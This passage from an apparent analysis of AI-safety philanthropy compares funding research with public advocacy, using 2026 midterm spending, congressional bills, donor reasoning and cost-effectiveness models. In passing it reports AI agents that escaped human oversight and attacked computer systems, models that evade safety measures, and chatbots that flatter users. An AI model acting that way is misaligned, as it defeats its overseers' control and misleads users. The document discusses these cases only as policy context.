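| Candidates for Congress | 48 | 17 |
| Won | 41, with two races undecided | 10 |

Other counts are lower. The writer Molly White's tracker shows AI super PACs spending $79 million across 68 congressional seats (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). The larger totals probably include state races and transfers to other groups.

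Leading the Future won far more often, but mainly because it backed candidates who were going to win anyway. The cryptocurrency industry uses the same method. White's *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (2026) shows that the industry's main super PAC won all 74 races where its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive races. By late October, AI super PACs had put only 5% of their direct spending into contested general election races, according to Sledge. Leading the Future's network spent $4.8 million on one such race, backing Darline Graham, a Republican senator in South Carolina. She lost to a Democrat who had called her "Data Center Darline".

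The most expensive fight was over Bores in a Democratic primary in New York City. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million to support him. He came second. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety and has since endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies. The two networks spent about $23 million on a choice between two candidates who both wanted regulation. Leading the Future may still have scared other legislators, which was arguably its goal. But the candidates who wrote AI laws in California and Colorado both won seats in Congress with Public First's help.

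The results also cast doubt on how much influence either side bought. Most Republicans backed by either network in the closest races lost, which suggests the national swing to the Democrats mattered more than anyone's position on AI. Some of the candidates Leading the Future backed disagree with it. It spent over $2 million on Byron Donalds, the new governor of Florida, who later supported the kind of state AI rules its donors oppose. It also gave $200,000 to help Nathaniel Moran, a co-sponsor of the AI Kill Switch Act in Congress.

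Smaller groups had mixed results. Guardrails Alliance, another safety group, spent more than $1 million against the California Democrat Jimmy Gomez and $300,000 supporting the woman who beat him, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*. A $100,000 donation could matter in a race of that size, but it would have been less than 1% of Public First's spending on Bores. Kalla and Broockman's experiments also suggest that campaigning persuades more voters in primaries, where they can't choose by party.

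Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'* cites an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. Wiblin thinks AI was perhaps the fourth or fifth most important reason for the swing. His estimate is more believable, because people asked about one issue tend to say it mattered.

Most of the political effect of public concern about AI seems to have come from opposition to data centres. Voters rejected them in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, and Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, says that opposition to them helped shape key races. Local votes are the most direct way the public has limited AI companies so far, because a company can't build where voters forbid it. But people who oppose a data centre may be worried about noise or electricity bills, so groups that warn about extinction can't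 take credit for all those votes, and may not be able to turn them into support for the rules they want.

### Incidents, employees and lobbyists

In Congress, incidents had a clearer effect than campaigns. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in July, the same month as the Hugging Face breach. The sponsors of the Stop Rogue AI Act cited the breach when they announced their bill in September, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

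On September 8, researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". Within days, dozens of members of Congress were promoting proposals. In Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*, policy adviser Sam Silverman said most politicians were hearing from a researcher for the first time. If he is right, earlier outreach had reached few of them. By May, ControlAI had briefed 18 members of Congress and staff in more than 90 offices.

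Outreach may have helped to prepare a few of them. When ControlAI began its work, Lieu was the only sitting legislator in the world who had signed a statement on AI extinction risk. Three years after that statement, he had a bill ready when the breach made his colleagues listen. He might have written one anyway, but the order of events suggests that a campaign can find a politician who is willing to act, and that an incident can then persuade others to listen to that politician.

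None of this has yet produced a federal law. The Straits Times' *Alarm over AI grows as a divided US Congress struggles to act* reported that no bill was close to passing before the election, and that members of Congress disagreed within their parties as well as between them. A law needs 60 votes in the Senate, so a company that wants no law can succeed by lobbying to help keep 41 senators opposed, even when the public is hostile.

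Employees may influence their companies more than voters do. Brockman had already given Leading the Future $25 million and planned to give another $25 million, but withdrew after a backlash from OpenAI's staff. Hashim and Irwin say that reporting by Transformer, their own publication, partly fuelled that backlash. If it did, a few articles read by OpenAI's staff helped keep $25 million out of the industry's campaign. That is nearly half of Leading the Future's total spending, and a far larger effect than a donor could expect from spending what the articles cost on advertisements. But the journalists are judging their own work, and the staff were also angry about the attack on Bores.

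### Turning AI safety into a party issue

When one party adopts an issue, the other may oppose it. In 2026, Democrats across the country ran against technology companies (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026, *Dems made Big Tech a foil*), while the industry's biggest donors gave mostly to Republicans. President Trump has called the idea that AI will destroy the world a "hoax". A film or advertisement could make a law harder to pass if it persuades Democrats but convinces Republicans that AI safety is their opponents' issue.

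A campaign aimed only at Democrats can't win the Republican votes a bill would need in Congress. Democrats won 56 Senate seats and at least 250 in the House. If they all supported a bill, they would still need four Republican senators to reach 60 votes. To override a veto by Trump, they would need 11 Republican senators and up to 40 Republican representatives.

So far, Republican voters have not turned against regulation. According to Wiblin, almost 80% of them want to keep AI safety rules even if that slows development. Republican senators such as Josh Hawley and Marsha Blackburn have pushed for action, and Ted Cruz, who leads the Senate committee responsible for technology, called the risks "scary stuff". Campaigners can protect this bipartisan support by using conservative speakers and avoiding attacks on one party. Public First tried this by funding Republicans too, but several of them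 lost, leaving fewer Republican allies in Congress.

### Provoking the industry to spend more

If companies match every dollar that safety groups spend, a donation may achieve nothing. This objection is weaker in the American case because the industry started spending first. Leading the Future launched in August 2025, and Public First followed months later to counter it. If safety donors had stayed out, the industry's spending would have gone unopposed.

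The usual reply is that public distrust makes matching more expensive for the industry. AIGSI × AISGF argues that making the threat salient raises the cost of interfering with regulation. The election offers some support for this. A policy adviser quoted by NDTV Profit expects members of Congress to fear voters on this issue more than pro-AI spending. In the Bores race, though, the safety side spent almost twice as much as its opponents and still lost.

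Making the companies spend money does little good in itself, since Leading the Future's $54 million is about 0.6% of what Anthropic alone spent on computing and infrastructure in half a year. The reply works only if the industry's dollars buy less influence than the campaigners' dollars. That is plausible while voters are angry, but less so for private meetings with ministers, where public distrust matters less.

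### Attacks on the people who pay

David Sacks's accusation that donors manufactured the public's fear of AI can hurt a campaign even if it is false, because politicians may dismiss real concern as paid for. The accusation has some basis, since a few donors paid for much of the early work.

Campaigners can reply that their campaigns were too small to explain why two-thirds of voters told NBC's exit poll that AI would do society more harm than good. If they do, they can't also tell donors that their films and articles changed public opinion. The truth is somewhere between these two claims, which makes outreach look both less sinister and less cost-effective.

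Another defence is a broader alliance, which makes it harder to describe the movement as one billionaire's project. The Pro-Human AI Coalition, for example, brings together more than 50 organisations on four continents. Groups can also publish their donors' names before a critic does.

### Warnings that seem wrong

A campaign can lose credibility if the disaster doesn't come. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, has put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. If nothing terrible has happened by 2036, the public may think he was wrong, even though he thought extinction much less likely than not. Some viewers of the *AI 2027* film will treat an uneventful 2027 as proof that its warning was wrong.

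A successful campaign has the same problem, because people who see no disaster may decide that the precautions were unnecessary. Campaigners can reduce this problem by making some claims that people can check sooner. ControlAI's amendment in March 2026 described AI systems that could escape human oversight and attack computer systems. Four months later, OpenAI's agents did something similar. Campaigners who had predicted only extinction would have had less evidence to cite.

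### Laws that miss the target

Frightened politicians may pass the wrong law, partly because it is hard to define what to ban. Sobel's bill covers AI that can seriously damage Britain's security because it can get around the human authorities, which would be hard to establish before anyone has built the system. The ban proposed in Congress by Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar covers systems that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities". That might include systems already in use if read loosely, or might not apply until too late if read strictly.

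Popular measures can also fail to reduce the risk. Blocking a data centre in one city may only move it to another. Mondaq argues that a shutdown power would work only with international agreement on when to use it. And if Congress needs a two-thirds majority to pass a bill, it may weaken the bill until it does very little, and politicians can then claim to have dealt with the problem.

The remedy is to have good drafts ready before politicians want them. The Frontier Act, a bill already in the House, would license independent organisations to assess AI companies and let the commerce secretary suspend development that poses an "imminent catastrophic risk". People with technical knowledge have to work out details like these, so the risk of bad laws is partly a reason to fund policy research and safety research alongside outreach. That risk is a weaker reason to avoid outreach, since politicians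 alarmed by an incident will write laws whether or not campaigners are involved.

### Advertising for the companies

People who hear that AI may become powerful enough to end the world also learn that it may be enormously valuable. In 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that Eliezer Yudkowsky had got many people interested in building advanced AI, helped DeepMind find funding and was critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman may have been teasing a critic, but several founders of leading AI companies have said that concern about the risks was a reason to build the technology themselves. Early warnings therefore probably helped create the race that campaigners now want to stop.

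Today's outreach is less likely to have this effect. When DeepMind was looking for its first investors, few people took advanced AI seriously, so one persuasive writer could matter. By 2026, companies were spending tens of billions of dollars, and people already knew that AI was a good career. Companies still use danger as a selling point, though. TechRadar's *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems* points out that OpenAI and Anthropic advertised their cybersecurity models as too dangerous for the general public, and suggests that this "fear-based marketing" has backfired by prompting calls for regulation.

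Governments may be a bigger concern than investors. The Republican speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, responded to the September warnings by saying that hasty regulation would make America "lose the race to China". A politician who learns that superintelligence could overpower a state may want to ban it, or may want his own country to get it first. This is partly why ControlAI asks for an international ban. A campaign that raises the alarm without proposing one is more likely to encourage the race.

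## What have donors who compared the two routes concluded?

The few donors who have published a direct comparison mostly prefer advocacy to research, but they usually mean advocacy to lawmakers, not the general public. The largest funders still give more to research and have published less about why. The two sides disagree mainly about whether researchers can make advanced AI safe in time and whether governments would act well. Several of these donors would gain if other donors followed their advice.

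### Michael Dickens's case for advocacy

Michael Dickens, who gives away his own money and publishes his reasons, says in *Where I Am Donating in 2025* (Dickens, 2025) that he wants a global ban on developing superintelligent AI until someone has proved it safe. He puts the chance of catastrophe at around 50% and doesn't expect alignment research or moderate regulation to prevent it. He doesn't expect a ban to happen either. He calls campaigning for a ban "a bad plan" but thinks the alternatives are worse.

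Dickens had built a rough model of the choice a year earlier. His median guesses were that solving alignment would cost about $100 billion and that the world would spend about $1 billion on it. In this model, a research donation makes a difference only if the true cost is very close to what the world spends, much as a vote matters only in a tie.

A simplified version shows how much depends on the donor's uncertainty. Let *d* be the gap between expected cost and expected spending in powers of ten, and *s* the standard deviation of the donor's uncertainty about that gap. Compared with a research dollar when the donor expects cost and spending to match:

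relative value of a research dollar = e^(−*d*² ÷ 2*s*²)

Under Dickens's guesses, *d* is 2. If *s* is 1, meaning the donor could easily be wrong by a factor of ten, a research dollar is worth about a seventh of what it would be in an even race. If *s* is 0.5, it is worth about a three-thousandth of what it would be in an even race.

In Dickens's own model, policy work was about three times as cost-effective as research. Somewhat more pessimistic inputs raised the ratio above 1,000. The ratio fell below 1 if researchers had close to an even chance of solving alignment without government help. Dickens had already chosen policy when he built the model and would have abandoned that choice only if no reasonable inputs supported it, so the model mainly explains his view rather than testing it.

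Rethink Priorities later commissioned Dickens to survey the field. The survey, published in September 2025, covers 34 areas and 77 organisations. In its summary, Rethink Priorities described policy advocacy and communication as neglected, and estimated that work on getting safety ideas adopted receives less than a tenth as much money as research. But in the main text, Dickens says he hasn't seriously tried to estimate the amounts.

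The survey also didn't compare research projects with advocacy projects. Rethink Priorities had asked for a broad review, but Dickens narrowed it at the start to advocacy about AI risk and AI's effects on animals. He doubted that he would have recommended any alignment projects if he had reviewed them. He has no background in policy, spent three months on the survey, and says he spent an hour on some topics that could have filled a PhD dissertation.

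He narrowed it this way because philanthropists and AI companies both pay for technical research, and several funders already search for neglected ideas there. He thinks the companies spend most of their policy money opposing safety rules. He also prefers advocacy to policy research, partly because Jason Green-Lowe had estimated from LinkedIn data that there are three governance researchers for every advocate. Green-Lowe had an interest in that conclusion because he ran an advocacy group, the Center for AI Policy, which has shut down.

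Another reason Dickens gives is lack of time. Ideally, he writes, people would spend 10 to 20 years working out how to govern AI and then campaign for what they had agreed on, but transformative AI may arrive first. He also thinks good regulation is closer than a solution to alignment. California's legislature passed an AI safety bill, SB 1047, in 2024, and it failed only because the governor vetoed it. Its passage through the legislature is weaker evidence than it looks, because companies can concentrate their lobbying on the governor, who can stop a bill alone. New York's governor insisted on weakening the RAISE Act after the legislature had passed it.

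Some people Dickens respects think advocacy backfires by default. He admits he doesn't understand why, and that he may be missing something important. He worries less about badly written laws because legislators can amend them. His brief look at past cases suggested that weak rules lead to stronger ones more often than not, though he also found counterexamples.

At the end of 2025, he planned to give $40,000 to PauseAI US, which organises protests and letter-writing campaigns to Congress. Protests were not among his favourite uses of money. He preferred lobbying in principle, but found it hard to tell which lobbyists were effective. He knew of nobody else running letter campaigns. He didn't try to evaluate video projects. A commenter on *Where I Am Donating in 2024* had objected that PauseAI US was unable to avoid potentially harmful actions, and that donating to it made things worse.

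PauseAI makes the most direct case for working with the public instead of lawmakers. *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it* argues that politicians already hear convincing arguments but have no voters who care about extinction. One member of the European Parliament told PauseAI that she agreed with it but couldn't act without public support. This fits the evidence that how much people care about an issue matters more than whether they agree. But PauseAI was asking for donations, and it hasn't yet shown that its protests and events make voters care about extinction.

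### The case for political giving

In spring 2026, *if you want us to win; choose advocacy instead* urged donors to give to lobbying groups instead of research charities. It argues that safety research matters only if companies use it, and that most won't if it slows them down or cuts their profits. A law would make safeguards compulsory and might also give researchers more time. It says individuals should pay for this work because legal limits and fears for their reputation hold back large funders but not individuals.

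Its evidence that lobbying works comes mostly from the industry's successes. Nvidia, which makes AI chips, spent $4.95 million on federal lobbying in 2025, seven times as much as the year before. The Trump administration then loosened limits on chip exports to China, and Congress dropped a bill that would have made chipmakers fill American orders first. But Nvidia wanted fewer rules, and it is much easier to stop a bill than to pass one, so safety groups that want new laws would probably get less influence for the same money.

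In a reply, Dickens argued that the choice between research and advocacy matters more than a group's tax status. PauseAI and Palisade Research, which demonstrates dangerous AI abilities to policymakers, are both 501(c)(3)s. He thought both were short of money because most big funders dislike advocacy. If he is right, donors can support underfunded advocacy and still deduct the gift. He wasn't sure the shortage would last another year.

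Another reader, with five or six years' experience in advocacy and lobbying, had seen only one or two suitable AI safety jobs in Britain in the previous 6 to 12 months. This is one person's experience, but it suggests that advocacy groups could find staff if they had the money to pay them.

The post also repeats a bolder claim about politics, though its author had neither checked it nor spoken to Zach Stein-Perlman, the donor adviser who made it. In a reply to *AI policy 501(c)(4) recommendations for individual donors?* (Eevee, 2025), Stein-Perlman wrote that some gifts to politicians and political committees seemed five times as effective as the best 501(c)(4)s. He gave no calculation, but offered details privately to US permanent residents who were ready to give at least $20,000.

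If the estimate is right, it easily outweighs the tax advantage of research. For a donor with an income of $5 million who gives $1 million, a non-deductible gift must do about 52% more good per dollar than a deductible one to make up for the lost deduction. Political gifts would roughly meet that standard even if the best 501(c)(4) did only 30% as much good per dollar as research, because doing five times as much good as that 501(c)(4) would mean doing about 1.5 times as much as research.

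But he made the estimate in October 2025, and opportunities like these end with the election. Eric Neyman, who also writes recommendations on AI advocacy, had publicly suggested giving to Alex Bores, who lost. One defeat doesn't refute the estimate, but a donor today would need a new one based on the next set of candidates.

### What the large funders say

Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) divides its grants into three groups: visibility (finding out what AI systems can do), safeguards against the risks, and capacity (people and institutions able to work on them). Its examples include Cybench, a test of whether models can carry out cyberattacks, Redwood Research's methods for controlling models that try to evade safety measures, and courses that have trained more than 4,500 people. Coefficient Giving does not claim that research is better than advocacy.

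None of the successes Coefficient Giving lists is a public campaign, although it did pay Epoch AI to publish data on AI progress that newspapers use. Coefficient Giving chose the examples itself, and they show that other people used the work it funded, but not how much the risk fell.

Coefficient Giving comes closest to arguing for research when it admits that it was slow to act on the view that advances in AI were increasing the returns to technical safety work. By 2025 it was trying to catch up. Better models had given researchers useful tools, and more qualified people wanted to work on safety. In late 2024, *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities* had suggested that Coefficient Giving was probably giving too little to technical non-profits, partly because it had trouble hiring staff to assess them. Its research grants have grown rapidly since then, but the growth may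 partly correct that shortage, so it is weak evidence that Coefficient Giving has judged outreach to be worse.

No large funder seems to have published a full argument for giving the next dollar to research, but a donor could make a reasonable one. Current models show some of the failures that researchers once had to imagine, and automated researchers can test hundreds of fixes cheaply. Incidents such as the Hugging Face breach alarm politicians without a campaign, whereas the effects of persuasion fade within weeks. Even alarmed politicians can only require safeguards that somebody has invented. On this view, outreach often pays for attention that would have come anyway, while research gives governments more safeguards to require.

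The case for funding safety research is weakest where companies would do the work themselves or would ignore the results. It is therefore much stronger for work on measuring neglected dangers and on safeguards that a regulator could require than for another fix for chatbots that flatter their users.

Coefficient Giving also says it can usually direct outside donors to grants two to five times as cost-effective as the marginal AI grants of Good Ventures, the foundation that provides most of its money. This estimate does not compare research with outreach. Part of the advantage comes from groups that Good Ventures chooses not to fund, which may include some conservative policy groups, and part comes from groups that don't want to depend on one donor.

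Suppose a group will take no more than half its budget from Good Ventures, which is willing to give more. If someone else gives the group $100,000, it can accept another $100,000 from Good Ventures. The donor can't take credit for the full value of the second $100,000, because Good Ventures would otherwise have spent it elsewhere. But this is much better than the usual case, in which a large funder gives a group less because someone else gave more. Coefficient Giving made the claim while inviting wealthy donors to use its advice, so it has an interest in donors believing it.

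*AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, by a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, gives two more reasons why a good group may be short of money. The group may want the money for projects below Coefficient Giving's standard, or it may be waiting for someone to assess its request. A donor should treat these cases differently. In the first, an informed funder has judged that the money would do more good elsewhere. In the second, a gift may let good work start months earlier.

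The explanation was a reply to a recommender for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, who had named five groups that he thought could use another $10 million: Palisade, METR, MATS, the research group Apollo and the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism. So he saw gaps in research and training as well as in communication.

Longview Philanthropy funds both technical research and policy work. According to Longview's *Grantmaking*, staff ask what would happen without each grant, and recommend it only if at least two of them think it exceptional. They give donors numerical predictions and the best case against the grant, then check later whether it did what they expected. Longview describes itself as risk-neutral and looks for rare, very large successes. This method doesn't favour research, since a campaign with a small chance of changing an important law could also qualify. But the predictions go to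 Longview's clients, so other donors can't tell how accurate they have been.

EA Funds is replacing the Long-Term Future Fund with a fund that will focus on technical safety and governance and give some support to field-building and forecasting. EA Funds thinks the field has too few organisations. That would be a reason to start campaign groups as well as research groups, but the new fund's stated priorities don't mention public outreach.

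The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which Dickens trusts more than any other grantmaker, has been more open to advocacy. It offered to match 2025 donations to MIRI up to $1.3 million and to Palisade up to $900,000. A match doesn't show that the fund favours a group, though, because applicants can choose to take part of their grant as a match. *SFF 2026 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement* says the matches are meant to bring in more donors and make recipients more independent, and states no preference for advocacy.

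### Why they disagree

The biggest disagreement is about whether researchers can solve alignment in the time left. In Dickens's model, research comes out ahead only if they have close to an even chance of succeeding, and he thinks their chances are much worse. Coefficient Giving's grants make more sense if partial progress also helps, for example by keeping models under control while they do useful safety work. The experiments with automated researchers give some support to the view that partial progress helps, but they tested known failures in today's models. Dickens is worried about far more capable systems, so he could accept every result without changing his mind.

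Dickens and Caleb Watney, who now leads public policy at Coefficient Giving, also disagree about governments. Dickens wants laws soon and trusts legislators to improve them later. Watney, in *A Long Sequence of Small, Correct Decisions*, is less sure what the right rules will be. He wants institutions, inside and outside government, that can act on what they learn and keep mistakes fixable. Someone who agrees with him may prefer to fund expert staff and testing bodies before public pressure. The two approaches conflict most if AI develops faster than institutions can learn.

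Donors' views on a halt affect which campaigns they consider good. Dickens supports milder measures, such as protecting whistleblowers and monitoring computing power, mainly because they could make a halt easier later. A donor who thinks a halt would give the lead to a less careful country might consider campaigns for those measures harmful, but could still support groups that want safety tests and export controls.

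People who distrust AI companies also judge the results of research funding differently. Coefficient Giving counts it as a success that people from the MATS programme have gone to work at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Dickens thinks the companies that did most to speed up AI did so in the name of safety, so he could see those jobs as helping to build something dangerous. If half of a programme's graduates join such companies, two donors can agree on how many people it trained but disagree about whether it did more good than harm.

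The donors are less divided over unmeasured effects than one might expect, because they all rely on judgement. Coefficient Giving can count people trained and tests adopted, and ControlAI can count signatures, but neither can show how much it has reduced the risk. Deciding whose judgement to trust is harder. Dickens thinks a large minority of people in AI safety predictably make things worse. He calls himself unqualified to evaluate policy groups, but does it anyway because he trusts nobody else enough to do it for him. ControlAI is his tentative favourite among the groups to which donations aren't tax-deductible, partly because it publishes so much about its work.

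### Advice for small donors and large funders

Most of the advice to fund advocacy is for individuals in the United States. Eevee argues that individuals should leave 501(c)(3)s to the big foundations, which can't easily fund 501(c)(4)s. That advice could be right even if both kinds of group did the same good per dollar. In addition, many people with modest incomes take the standard deduction, so they lose little or no tax benefit by giving to a group that can lobby.

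Many small gifts are sometimes worth more than one large one. Someone at Americans for Responsible Innovation told Dickens that its best opportunities depend on small donors because the law caps what each person may give to a candidate. Transformer's *AI safety’s ‘hard money’ may be its secret weapon in the midterms* reported that Anthropic employees were giving directly to campaigns at an unusual rate. Candidates can use these gifts in ways they can't use a super PAC's money, although this kind of giving becomes less neglected as more money arrives. The Secure AI Project, a policy group, also wanted individual donations of any size because they would show broad support.

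Larger gifts open up other options:

| Size of gift | What becomes available | Source |
|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | Stein-Perlman's advice on politicians and political committees | Eevee |
| $100,000 | Direct gifts to ControlAI | *if you want us to win; choose advocacy instead* |
| Over $100,000 a year | Longview's advice | Trazzi |
| $250,000 a year | Coefficient Giving's advice | Coefficient Giving |

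People who give less have often used pooled funds. According to *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF*, Longview's Emerging Challenges Fund received $1.5 million from 2,171 donors in 2025, an average of about $690. Donors whose money is already in a donor-advised fund also have fewer options. Dickens keeps most of his charitable money in one and can't use it for political groups, which is partly why his main gift went to a 501(c)(3).

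A large funder can't just follow the same advice with more money. A gift of $10 million would be more than 30 times what the biggest AI safety 501(c)(4) spent on lobbying in 2025. It would have to fund new staff and new groups, which take time to build. The first $100,000 for lobbying may therefore do much more good than the last $100,000.

A large donor's identity also affects the work it funds. Coefficient Giving notes that conservative groups benefit from visibly conservative donors, and European groups from European donors. Many think tanks outside the United States avoid its money because they don't want to seem influenced by an American organisation. A British donor's $100,000 might therefore help a British policy group more than the same sum from Coefficient Giving. The donor's identity matters much less for technical research, because it doesn't change whether a method works.

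The largest funders may be limited more by staff than by their budgets for research or outreach. Coefficient Giving now tries to identify missing organisations and recruit people to found them, which takes far more staff time per dollar than choosing among applications. It expected a new AI grantmaker to direct more than $30 million in the first year, and said that failing to hire one usually left that money unspent for another year. Coefficient Giving made this claim in a job advertisement, so it had reason to stress the shortage. But if the claim is roughly right, a funder with hundreds of millions of dollars could achieve more by hiring another good grantmaker than by moving a few million from research to outreach.

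## What would an explicit estimate have to assume?

In an informal 2024 survey, people with experience of AI safety valued a good video explainer as much as about two new safety researchers. Comparing the two per dollar also requires guesses about whether companies use research, whether attention changes laws, and what a law is worth. Under plausible guesses, either option could do far more per dollar than the other. If very capable AI arrives soon, each dollar spent training new researchers produces much less work. Attention fades faster than knowledge, so some outreach money may do more good after an incident than before one.

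### What respondents thought a researcher was worth

The blogger Scott Alexander asked readers who had worked in AI alignment, especially as grantmakers, how they would trade off different achievements. He kept 50 of the 61 responses, mostly dropping people who had failed a comprehension question. Respondents compared each achievement with one extra technical researcher graduating from a programme like MATS, so they could say, for example, that one new AI journalist was worth two new researchers. They also rated $1 million for a smart grantmaker who shared their values, which gave a median value of $125,000 per researcher.

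Readers worked out other exchange rates in the comments on *Results of an informal survey on AI grantmaking*. Converted into researchers, the medians are roughly these:

| Achievement | Worth in new researchers |
|---|---|
| US AI policy improves by 5 percentage points | 65 |
| One big AI company's approach to safety improves by 5 points | 20 |
| An extraordinary policy person | 15 |
| A technical AI academic | 5 |
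| A good video explainer | 2 |
| An AI journalist | 1.2 |
| A typical policy person | 0.7 |

The respondents in effect valued a 5-point improvement in US policy the same as $8.1 million for a good grantmaker. One reader thought they greatly overrated the alignment community compared with the US government, which can make binding rules for all the leading companies. Another replied that the best AI think tanks seemed influential and were asking for only $2 million to $5 million, so $8.1 million might buy such an improvement.

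They may also have had different improvements in mind. Alexander asked respondents to imagine the range of possible US policies, ranked by their own standards, and to move its centre from the 50th percentile to the 55th. One reader at first took 5% to mean a small gain in government competence, which the reader considered "very close to 0". After seeing the definition, that reader would probably still have chosen the 32.5 video explainers that were equal in value to the 5% improvement, based on the median answers.

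These values don't include costs. At MATS's 2025 price of $40,800 per extra fellow, two researchers cost $81,600, so a good explainer, if it is worth two researchers, has to cost less than that to beat MATS. The *AI 2027* film cost about $160,000, which would have paid for almost four fellows. But if half of those fellows would have become safety researchers anyway, each new researcher costs $81,600, and a good explainer can cost up to $163,200. The film then just beats MATS even if it was worth only two researchers. With 8.9 million views, it was probably much better than a good explainer.

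### Later attempts at a common measure

Abramovitch and Chen hoped to extend their work on YouTube channels so that donors could compare training, policy work and research in shared units, but they haven't published the other parts. *We're building grantmaking.ai* describes a public database where experienced reviewers would list their favourite projects and explain their choices. The platform has since opened its first grant round and set aside $100,000 for its best commenters to distribute, according to *$1M AI x-risk grant round is live on grantmaking.ai*. Donors could learn from this which projects several reviewers like, but not how much good funding a researcher does compared with funding a video.

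An employee of FutureSearch, which makes an AI forecasting tool, tried a different measure in *Using forecasts to inform donation decisions* (2026). For each of 18 funding proposals, the tool estimated the chance that an outsider would publicly take a costly action based on the project's new work by the end of 2028. It estimated this chance with no gift, a partial gift and the full amount requested. The forecast with no gift allows for other donors stepping in, so the difference between it and a forecast with a gift estimates the gift's own effect.

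The last column below divides the gain by the amount requested.

| Proposal | What counts as success | Request | Chance without and with the gift | Points gained per $100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Camp | Safety groups adopt two of its outputs | $50,000 | 16%, 26% | 20 |
| Abram Demski's alignment theory | Two safety groups adopt it | $144,000 | 22%, 33% | 7.6 |
| ControlAI | 250 parliamentarians from G7 countries outside the US back its statements | $1 million | 39%, 70% | 3.1 |
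| PauseAI US | Ten members of Congress sign its letter | $450,000 | 7%, 15% | 1.8 |
| Transluce, which builds tools for testing models | Two AI companies or government institutes record using them | $1.96 million | 21%, 31% | 0.5 |

ControlAI has the largest total gain of the 18, but the camp has a larger gain per dollar. The forecasts also show diminishing returns. ControlAI's first $250,000 adds 15 points, or 6 per $100,000, while the remaining $750,000 adds about 2 per $100,000.

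None of this shows which gift reduces the risk more, because 250 parliamentarians signing a statement may matter much more or much less than two groups using a camp's research. The exercise also left out projects that didn't fit the measure. The FutureSearch employee gave Doom Debates as an example of awareness work that the measure captures poorly, so the forecasts are more informative about policy advocacy than about public outreach.

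### An illustrative model

To compare the routes directly, a donor has to estimate every step between the money and the outcome. The model below does this for a gift of $100,000. It counts adopted results, meaning useful research findings that an AI company puts into practice.

research value = researcher-years × share that would not have happened anyway × chance of a useful result per year × chance of adoption

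outreach value = people reached × share lastingly moved × effect of each on a law's chances × value of the law − expected harm

| Factor | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher-years | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Share that would not have happened anyway | 10% | 100% |
| Chance of a useful result per year | 3% | 30% |
| Chance of adoption | 8% | 80% |
| **Research value, in adopted results** | **0.0003** | **0.3** |
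| People reached | 2 million | 2 million |
| Share lastingly moved | 0.05% | 3% |
| Effect of each person on the law's chances | 4 in 10 billion | 4 in 1 billion |
| Value of the law, in adopted results | 100 | 1,000 |
| **Outreach value before harm, in adopted results** | **0.00004** | **0.24** |

The number of researcher-years assumes that an independent researcher costs $80,000 a year. The number of people reached assumes a price of $0.05 per view, taken from the 2024 election, and counts each view as a different person. The share of those people who are persuaded comes from the persuasion experiments and experts' guesses about how much of the effect remains outside the experiments. The other ranges are invented. For instance, the effect on the law assumes that persuading 2.5 million people, about 1% of American adults, raises the law's chances of passing by 0.1 to 1 percentage points.

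For research, three inputs are each uncertain by a factor of ten, so the high estimate is 1,000 times the low one (10 × 10 × 10), and an adopted result could cost anywhere from about $330,000 to about $330 million. The highest outreach estimate is 6,000 times the lowest, and the research and outreach ranges overlap almost completely.

The factors are unlikely to all be at their low ends at once. If each range covers 90% of the donor's uncertainty on a logarithmic scale, and the errors are independent, the thousandfold range for research narrows to about 54-fold. The middle estimate is that research does three times as much good as outreach, but the 90% range runs from outreach doing nine times as much good to research doing 80 times as much.

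The threefold advantage depends on the invented value of the law. If the law is worth 300 to 3,000 adopted results instead of 100 to 1,000, the routes are about equal. Someone like Dickens, who expects research to fail without a ban, would choose a much higher figure.

An estimate has to subtract expected harm, which can change the answer. If a quarter of public awareness campaigns reduce a law's chances by as much as the others raise them, the average effect falls by half. If half of them do, the average effect is zero, however many people they reach. A full model would also subtract the harm research does, since some findings make AI more capable.

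*Microdooms averted by working on AI safety* uses a more direct unit, the microdoom, which is a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe. A donor still has to decide how far to trust the result. A commenter on the piece cites a 2011 argument by Holden Karnofsky, then at GiveWell, that donors shouldn't take even unbiased expected-value estimates literally, because a very uncertain estimate should do little to change what they already believed.

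Suppose a donor starts by thinking the two routes are about equally good, with roughly a two-thirds chance that they are within a factor of three of each other. After combining that belief with the model's estimate, the donor should think research is about 1.3 times as good, not three times. A model this uncertain is more useful for finding which assumptions matter than for choosing where to give.

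Those assumptions can be hard to find even when the code is public. A reader of *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* looked for the tenfold difference in ability that the model was supposed to include and found every ability setting equal to one.

### How each route depends on the other

The factors in the table also affect each other. Suppose researchers have 300 useful safeguards, each with a 15% chance of adoption, and a law would raise that chance to 50%. The law would then add an expected 300 × 0.35 = 105 adopted safeguards. If researchers had only 30 safeguards, it would add about 10.

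Companies also react to incidents. *Assessing the impact of safety work needs equilibrium*, the September 2026 argument about warning signs, implies that the share of safety work that would have happened anyway depends on how many incidents companies and governments have seen.

Economists often represent two inputs that need each other with a Cobb-Douglas function. If *R* is spending on research, *O* is spending on outreach and *k* is a constant:

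safety = *k* × *R*^*a* × *O*^*b*

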